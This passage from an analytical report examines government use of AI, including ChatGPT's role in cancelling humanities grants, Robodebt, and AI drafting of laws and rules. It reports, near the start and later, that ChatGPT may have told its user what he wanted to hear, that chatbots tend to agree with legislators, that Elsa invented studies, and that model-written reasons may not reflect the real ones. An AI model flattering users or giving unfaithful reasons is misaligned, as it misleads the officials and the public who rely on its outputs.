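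McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please its user. This is plausible, but the ruling does not depend on it, and the wording of the question alone could explain many of the odd answers. Someone could test this by running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI in the question and without the words "at all".

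The ruling requires the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but not to pay the grantees immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. ACLS told grantees that the ruling still applied in the meantime and urged them to file for reinstatement by 13 July.

The ruling came late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant to write a book about a temple theft and says NEH required her to take a year's leave for it. The grant year would have ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the court released McMahon's opinion.

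### Robodebt

Robodebt, which used no language model, compared the income that Australian welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. If someone appeared to have been overpaid, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*.

The main fault was income averaging. A casual worker might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June. She would correctly report no income for those 13 fortnights. The system would spread her A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights of the year and treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits. Averaging does little harm to someone with a steady salary, so the false debts tended to fall on people with irregular work, who are also likely to need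 benefits for part of the year.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The number of separate debts may be higher. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of these people.

The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Federal Court found income averaging unlawful in 2019, SBS reports. That November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero.

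Under that settlement the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, according to The Conversation. The second settlement needed court approval. The payments total about A$1.34 billion, nearly 1.8 times what the government had wrongly collected. RNZ (2025) puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion, which includes A$1.76 billion in forgiven debts, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. RNZ also reports that the royal commission found the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

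### When accusations outrun appeals

Once an agency has built an automated system, each extra accusation takes almost no extra work, but a person still has to read every appeal. This imbalance can do harm even if the system makes fewer mistakes than people do. The example below assumes that everyone the agency wrongly accuses will appeal, and that nobody else will.

| | Staff make the accusations | AI makes the accusations |
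|---|---|---|
| Accusations a month | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 5% |
| People wrongly accused a month | 10 | 500 |
| Appeals staff can decide a month | 50 | 50 |
| People waiting after a year | 0 | 5,400 |

When appeals arrive faster than staff can decide them, the queue grows by:

**monthly growth = (accusations × error rate) − appeals decided = (10,000 × 0.05) − 50 = 450**

Someone who joins the queue after a year waits nine years behind 5,400 other people. The AI is twice as accurate as the staff, but it has left thousands of people with no realistic way to clear their names.

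In practice, many wrongly accused people never appeal, because they do not understand the letter or cannot find old payslips. If only one in ten appeals, the agency receives 50 appeals a month and has no queue, while another 450 people a month may be paying money they do not owe. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system is accurate. The agency would learn more by checking a random sample of all the system's accusations, including those nobody disputed.

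To keep up with the errors, this agency would need ten times as many appeals staff, or it could limit itself to 1,000 accusations a month (50/0.05). It could also use AI to decide the appeals, but a model given the same incomplete records will tend to repeat the mistake. AI would be more useful for sorting the appeals, for example by picking out those that include payslips so that staff can cancel the plainly false debts first.

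Courts can correct many errors at once if the errors have the same cause. The Authors Guild sued on behalf of all of the roughly 1,400 humanities grantees (The Authors Guild), so one ruling covered everyone. But that ruling took 13 months, and Robodebt ran for more than four years. AERO's mistakes may differ from one grantee to the next, as in the example of the clinic's missing signatures. Each grantee might then have to challenge the mistake on its own, and a small charity may not have the lawyers that a large hospital has for this.

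### The officials' case for speed

Chiarello defends AERO by saying that auditors had documented serious failures for years while states and grantees "faced little to no consequences". Slow enforcement also hurts people. If a clinic wrongly charges a health programme $50,000 a month, a year's delay costs $600,000 that could have paid for treatment. HHS says its earlier enforcement efforts did not work. A language model could plausibly help it read thousands of audit reports and find recurring problems.

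This is a good argument for finding problems sooner, but a weaker one for penalising grantees before they can reply. Giving the clinic 30 days to answer would cost about $50,000, and the answer might show that the charges were correct. The extra month is also short compared with the five years that HHS says some problems have lasted.

DOGE had a different reason to hurry. Cavanaugh testified that it wanted to stop government employees from "dragging their feet on cancellations". Fox told McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that the White House had not applied any and called the message a "time pressure tactic". Waiting 30 days would have cost the government about $5,000 on a $60,000 grant paid evenly over a year. In that time, McDonald could have reviewed the answers that made no sense.

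### Safeguards before a penalty

An agency that uses AI to find cases can add some protections before it punishes anyone and still keep much of the speed. It should first state its reasons in enough detail for the recipient to check them. One version of the humanities letter said the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and was subject to termination for "several reasonable causes". The historian of plastics could have answered ChatGPT's actual reason in a sentence. But the government initially gave the court only 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and revealed the use of ChatGPT only after McMahon ordered it to produce more.

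Recipients also need notice and time to reply before the penalty takes effect. The humanities letter cancelled the grant immediately, claimed that "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notification process, and gave an email address for urgent questions only.

The person who decides should have the power to reject the AI's answer and the time to examine the case. McDonald had doubts but told DOGE it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh had the power, but only about 15 working days passed between their first meeting with NEH's leaders and the first letters, or nearly 100 grants a day. An agency could publish how often its reviewers overrule the AI. A rate near zero could mean that the tool is extremely good, but it more likely means that the reviewers aren't looking closely.

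An appeal before the penalty may be the most valuable protection, because it gives the agency a reason to avoid delay. If a grantee keeps its money until the agency has decided the appeal, a long queue holds up the agency's penalties, so the agency has a reason to hire more appeals staff or make fewer accusations. When the penalty comes first, the grantee goes without the money while it waits, and the agency has little reason to hurry.

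Strong evidence of theft should be an exception, because the money might be gone before anyone hears an appeal. The agency could then stop payments at once, but the freeze should end automatically after perhaps 30 days unless an official has reviewed the evidence and renewed it. HHS already has the power to withhold payments temporarily and could set this limit for AERO.

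## What the cases share and where judgements of them part

In this table of the nine cases, "no figure" means that nobody appears to have published one.

| Case | Step made faster | Time saved and who measured it | How people checked the output | Errors found | Who controlled the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British consultations | Sorting responses | Water review: 2 hours of sorting and 22 of checking (UK government). Transport tool: 50 to 70 percent of time and cost (the department's estimate) | Officials corrected themes and checked samples | In blind tests, the Transport tool missed a quarter of the analysts' themes | Two departments, using OpenAI and Google models |
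| South Coast comments | Writing to a regulator | No figure | The district contacted 172 named senders | Three of the five who replied knew nothing of their letters | A consultant and CiviClick, which denies that AI wrote the letters |
| FDA's Elsa | Gathering and summarising evidence | No figure | Reviewers check the sources themselves | Staff reported invented studies; no error rate | FDA, first with Anthropic's model, then Google's |
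| US Congress and Estonia | Drafting and checking bills | No figure; an anonymous adviser says AI drafts take longer to repair than to replace | House lawyers review drafts; Estonian officials can read the checker's warnings | Under 3 percent of summaries passed a congressional test; the Estonian checker rated 102 of 112 bills high risk | Staff with commercial chatbots; in Estonia, Luukas Ilves |
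| US Department of Transportation | Drafting rules | No figure; its general counsel promised drafts in 20 minutes | Staff would proofread | The demonstration draft reportedly lacked the regulation itself | The department, using Google's Gemini |
| Virginia and San Francisco | Searching existing law | San Francisco: at most about six months of reading (rough estimate). Virginia: no figure | San Francisco's lawyers read every result; Virginia's agencies decide on each flag | 3 of 50 results wrong in a Stanford test on San Francisco's code; Virginia: no figure | San Francisco's City Attorney with Stanford; Virginia's governor with Vulcan |
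| United Arab Emirates | The whole cycle, as a plan | Forecast of up to 70 percent (the Cabinet) | Officials would approve each change | No figure | The Cabinet; PwC and Presight helped write the plan |
| Inspections and tax audits | Choosing whom to check | No time figure; EPA found severe violations about 80 percent more often (field test by EPA and the developers) | Inspectors and examiners investigate | The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others | The agencies |
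| Health audits and humanities grants | Finding neglected problems, or grants to cancel | No figure | HHS has not said; DOGE staff did not read the applications | ChatGPT linked a history of plastics to DEI; HHS: no figure | HHS; DOGE |

Only EPA's test compared a tool with an agency's own choices in the field, and it counted violations but did not measure time. The official time figures all come from bodies that built, bought or announced the tool. No case has a before-and-after figure for the whole correction cycle, so people who disagree about these tools are relying mostly on what they expect from models and governments.

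### More detail in the law, or less

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, think AI can help understaffed legislatures. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), they cite research showing that the US state legislatures with the fewest resources copy the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. They argue that an AI tool could do as much for a legislator's office as several extra staff, at far lower cost.

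Sanders and Schneier expect Congress to use AI to write more intricate laws. Major laws passed between 1993 and 2014 were 65 percent more complex when different parties held Congress and the White House, because legislators wanted to limit the discretion of a president they opposed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court also overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill in what a statute left open. If AI lets Congress supply the details itself, power moves from the executive to the legislature. Sanders and Schneier do not promise that the public will benefit, and they think the risks resemble those of lobbying today.

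Luukas Ilves, who built Estonia's bill checker, wants far less detail in statutes. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Agentic State* that legislators set broad goals and that AI agents adjust the specific rules and thresholds "with limited or no human intervention". A city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below unhealthy levels at the lowest total cost, and the agent would then negotiate with companies' agents. A company's compliance agent could continuously report to the regulator whether the company meets the rules, without sharing the company's internal data. They point out that a certificate today may show only that a company complied on one day two years ago.

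These plans have opposite effects on the tempo gap. A detail in a statute stays until the legislature votes again, which is how American ozone requirements became tied to an outdated limit. If Sanders and Schneier are right about what Congress will do, AI could make laws more precise and harder to correct. The plan to use agents would remove most of the votes and comment periods that slow legal change, so it could save far more time than faster drafting.

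But it also moves political choices into the agent's instructions. Suppose a city must cut 100 tonnes of pollution. Cutting a tonne costs €1,000 in the centre, where at most 80 tonnes can be cut, and €3,000 by the harbour. Splitting the cut equally costs €200,000. The cheapest plan cuts 80 tonnes in the centre and 20 by the harbour, for €140,000, and leaves harbour residents with most of the remaining pollution. An agent told to minimise total cost will choose that plan unless somebody has set a limit for each neighbourhood.

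Ilves and colleagues would require a log of each agent's reasoning, a human override for high-risk decisions, a legally responsible person or institution for every agent, and published error rates. They do not explain how a government would test and reverse a self-adjusting rule that misfires. The log may also be less useful than it sounds, because a model's written reasons are not always the ones that produced its answer. A later edition extended the plan from ten layers of government to twelve, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*.

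### Fallible officials and the duty to give reasons

Cary Coglianese thinks AI should be compared with government as it really works. He calls the choice "algorithm versus algorithm" (Coglianese 2021), counting officials' existing decision procedures as algorithms too. Those procedures fail for well-known reasons, including tiredness and prejudice. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai add errors in group decision-making, some of which have led to major tragedies. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) gives the more ordinary example of the IRS, which in early 2022 faced a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns and wanted to hire up to 10,000 people to work through it.

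EPA's field test supports this approach, because the model did better than the agency's usual choices. The approach is less useful where nobody has measured the officials' performance either. Coglianese himself told McQue that language models cannot supply the "policy judgment" a good law needs, and that their speed and polish may seduce policymakers.

In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Bridget Dooling argues that regulators, who have a stronger legal duty than judges or legislators to give written reasons, may not hand that writing to contractors, interest groups or machines. She thinks even editing someone else's draft breaches the duty, because a busy official tends to accept its framing. Judges sometimes find that they cannot justify their first view of a case when they try to write it down, and a comparison of error rates would miss what is lost when someone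 else does the writing. Dooling accepts many other uses of AI in government.

Almost everyone who defends delay does so because of what officials do during it. Tara Aida, writing in Notice & Comment, accepts that agencies may become attached to a proposal long before the public comments on it. But she argues that writing out a defence can still change the writer's mind, and that a machine's first draft may remove that chance. Her argument is a good reason to protect the time officials spend writing and arguing, but it does not justify leaving a rule in a queue while nobody is thinking about it.

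Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Skerry argues in the group's memo that models lack expertise and cannot make moral choices, such as how much clean air is worth when nobody can price it. In a shorter article, *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, Skerry opposes only "unfettered" use, especially to deregulate. That position is easier to defend, because the memo's ban would also cover a tool that finds broken cross-references.

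In *Artificial intelligence challenging core State functions* (2023), Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law in Rome, sees AI as useful throughout the life of a rule but warns of discrimination and harm to democratic representation. She would let governments experiment, but recommends small steps within a general framework that each regulator adapts to its own work.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk but does not treat lawmaking uses as high-risk. Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights*, consider this a gap. They separate uses that are "core" to lawmaking from borderline and merely administrative ones, and count drafting, reviewing old law and sorting consultation responses as core. A tool that sorts responses could, for instance, merge groups that take similar positions for different reasons, and so misrepresent some of them. They look to codes of conduct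 and national rules to fill the gap, because the Act is hard to amend.

Their categories help to decide which uses need rules, but are less useful for judging how dangerous a particular use is. Virginia and San Francisco both searched old laws, for example, but Virginia's review was under pressure to meet a numerical target, while San Francisco's supervisors argued over the results in public.

### Whether the faster step was the slow one

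Sorting consultation responses is the best candidate for saving time with AI, since analysts can need months to do it by hand. In San Francisco, the political process took over a year after a search that took minutes, although the city might never have started without the search. Estonia had to change only a few words, but the procedure took two months. Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* points out that in American rulemaking, too, writing or deleting a short provision can be easy, but the agency still has to follow the whole procedure.

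Skerry claims that agencies already know what to regulate and that corporate and political opposition is their biggest obstacle. This can't be checked against GAO's figures, because the agencies kept no record of where staff time went. But opposition probably also creates work, because an agency that expects a lawsuit writes a longer analysis and answers more objections in advance. If so, a model that helps staff find weak points in a proposal could reduce some of the delay that opponents cause, which is an argument against Public Citizen's ban.

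Congress usually lacks the votes to pass more laws. Sanders and Schneier themselves blame gridlock for the small number it passes, and most of the bills its lawyers draft are never introduced. AI could matter more just after an election, when a new majority wants to rewrite many laws at once. Sanders and Schneier say this could make policy more responsive to voters or create more instability.

The argument that AI lets legislators do more work is stronger than the argument that it lets them work faster. In Vermont, where legislators have no offices or paid staff, Monique Priestley used language models to compare how other states protect the data they hold. McQue reports that the comparison led her to a law she had not been looking for, then to an advocacy group that knew about it, and finally to a bill based on California's version. This is one legislator's account, but the models helped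 her begin work she might not otherwise have done.

### When checking costs less than the work

Checking takes little effort when a person can compare the answer with one short passage, as San Francisco's lawyers did. It takes much more when the tool may have left something out, as with Elsa's summaries, or has written hundreds of pages of reasons. Ascher's principle, that agencies should avoid a model when checking its output would take as long as doing the work, distinguishes between these uses quite well.

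The main direct test of AI drafting a complete rule is already old. *AI-Generated Regulations* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes how Claude 3.5 drafted the final version of a Department of Transportation rule on airline refunds. The draft would not have saved staff significant time, because it ignored some public comments and dismissed others without real reasons. A current model would probably do better, but the department has not published a newer test.

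Coglianese's comparison improves the calculation, because people's work needs checking too. In the earlier illustration, a document took ten hours by hand, and the AI version needed six hours of checking and repair. If a supervisor would have spent two hours reviewing the human version, the saving rises from just under four hours to just under six.

Dooling would reject this calculation when it is applied to the reasons behind a rule. If officials work out their policy by writing, checking that every sentence is true does not replace that work. She could easily criticise DOGE's plan for mass repeals, because its slides allowed only 7 percent of the usual human involvement and gave lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed or final rule. A lawyer who can properly check 40 pages in an eight-hour day can check only two and a half pages in 30 minutes.

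Her rule against editing anyone else's draft seems too strict. Officials can rethink a policy while they edit, especially if they have already written down what they want and why. An agency could test her claim by randomly giving some teams a model's draft and others a blank page, then counting how often each team changes its proposal. Until then, it would be sensible for officials to write the first version of the reasons and use a model to look for weaknesses in it. That also fits Dooling's wish to let algorithms into "our loop".

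### What a better model would fix

Fabricated sources, missed themes and pointless warnings should all become rarer. Some of the weakest results came from models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 in AEI's test and GPT-4o in an early test of Consult.

Other failures would happen even with a perfect model. DOGE had no authority over the humanities grants, however accurately ChatGPT described them. Because the IRS chose to look for overclaimed tax credits, even a perfect search would have picked Black claimants nearly twice as often as others. A hospital that HHS wrongly penalises needs somebody to hear its appeal even if only one flag in a thousand is wrong.

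More errors could get past reviewers when a model improves. In an invented example, a model makes mistakes in 5 percent of its summaries and attentive reviewers catch 90 percent of those, so 0.5 percent of the summaries go out wrong. If the error rate drops to 1 percent but reviewers relax and catch only 30 percent of the mistakes, 0.7 percent go out wrong. Automation bias makes reviewers less careful in this way as they come to trust a model.

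Priestley worries that chatbots agree with their users, and legislators are often looking for support for something they already want to pass. Developers can train a model to disagree more, but these legislators may prefer one that agrees with them. The law professor Ryan Calo worries instead that models may keep lawmakers close to past practice because they learn from existing laws. Greater accuracy alone won't solve that, though a drafter could ask the model for alternatives.

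Public Citizen's case therefore depends partly on today's error rates and will weaken as they fall. Its objection to machines making moral choices and Dooling's argument about writing do not depend on error rates.

### Who gains more from speed

Even if officials and lobbyists have the same model, only the officials have to be right every time. Suppose a company generates 200 objections to a rule, and the agency's model drafts an answer to each within seconds. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes checking each answer, the agency needs 50 hours. The company can send its objections unchecked, because it loses little if 199 are worthless and one delays the rule. Speed therefore tends to favour outsiders in consultation and drafting.

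This weakens Sanders and Schneier's hope that AI will free legislators from lobbyists. A legislator without staff gains a lot from a chatbot, but a lobbyist can use one too, and has more time and a narrower goal. Schneier on Security's earlier essay *How AI Could Write Our Laws* explains that developers could use past bills and their proposed amendments, which Congress already publishes, to train a model to draft legislation. Lobbyists could use the same data to train a model of their own.

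In enforcement, the authority usually has the advantage. It holds the tax returns and inspection records, it can keep its selection method secret, and the person it accuses often has to find the evidence. This advantage can help the public, as with EPA's model, but an authority can also use it against people who have done nothing wrong, as in Robodebt.

### Three routes of capture

None of the nine cases shows a supplier steering a public decision. The UAE and Virginia cases only suggest the risk. Presight could sell the system it helped to plan, and Vulcan also serves a group that wants less regulation, though Virginia's governor had set his own targets for cuts. The FDA's forced switch from Claude to Gemini shows a different problem, dependence on a supplier. Sanders and Schneier warn that AI companies could tilt the laws their models write. A legislature could check for this by giving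 the same instructions to two companies' models and comparing the drafts.

The humanities grants are a case of capture by an **operator**. DOGE wrote the question, and the court found that the government had cancelled grants for their viewpoints. The Virginia case only suggests that an operator could capture a tool this way. As Rangone and Megale note, a review tool's results depend on whether its developer or the regulator that commissions it wants more rules or fewer. The racial gap in tax audits came from a badly chosen target and faulty predictions, with no sign that anyone meant to serve a private or partisan interest.

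Operators also gain power when they need fewer people. Ascher observes that the Trump administration is cutting the federal workforce while trying to rescind many regulations, and is turning to AI to do both. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that civil servants restrain a president partly because their values and interests differ from his. Software that carries out every instruction would weaken that restraint. The institute wants Congress to have a say over major AI systems, much as the Senate does over senior appointments. This could work for a system like the one the UAE plans, but it probably would not have covered two DOGE employees using a chatbot and a spreadsheet.

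The South Coast case shows an attempt at capture through the input, though nobody has proved that it changed the vote. AEI found that Claude 3.5 seemed to respond more to how many commenters held a position than to their arguments, a weakness that such a campaign could exploit. Some of the model's recommendations also leaned towards industry views that the real rule had not adopted, but no agency acted on that draft. Capture could take the same route at the FDA, because drug companies write many of the documents that Elsa summarises.

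Skerry adds that a model draws on its training data as well as the rulemaking record, so somebody could plant junk science online to influence a later rule. Retrieval reduces this danger but doesn't protect against forged comments, because the agency itself has to put those in the record.
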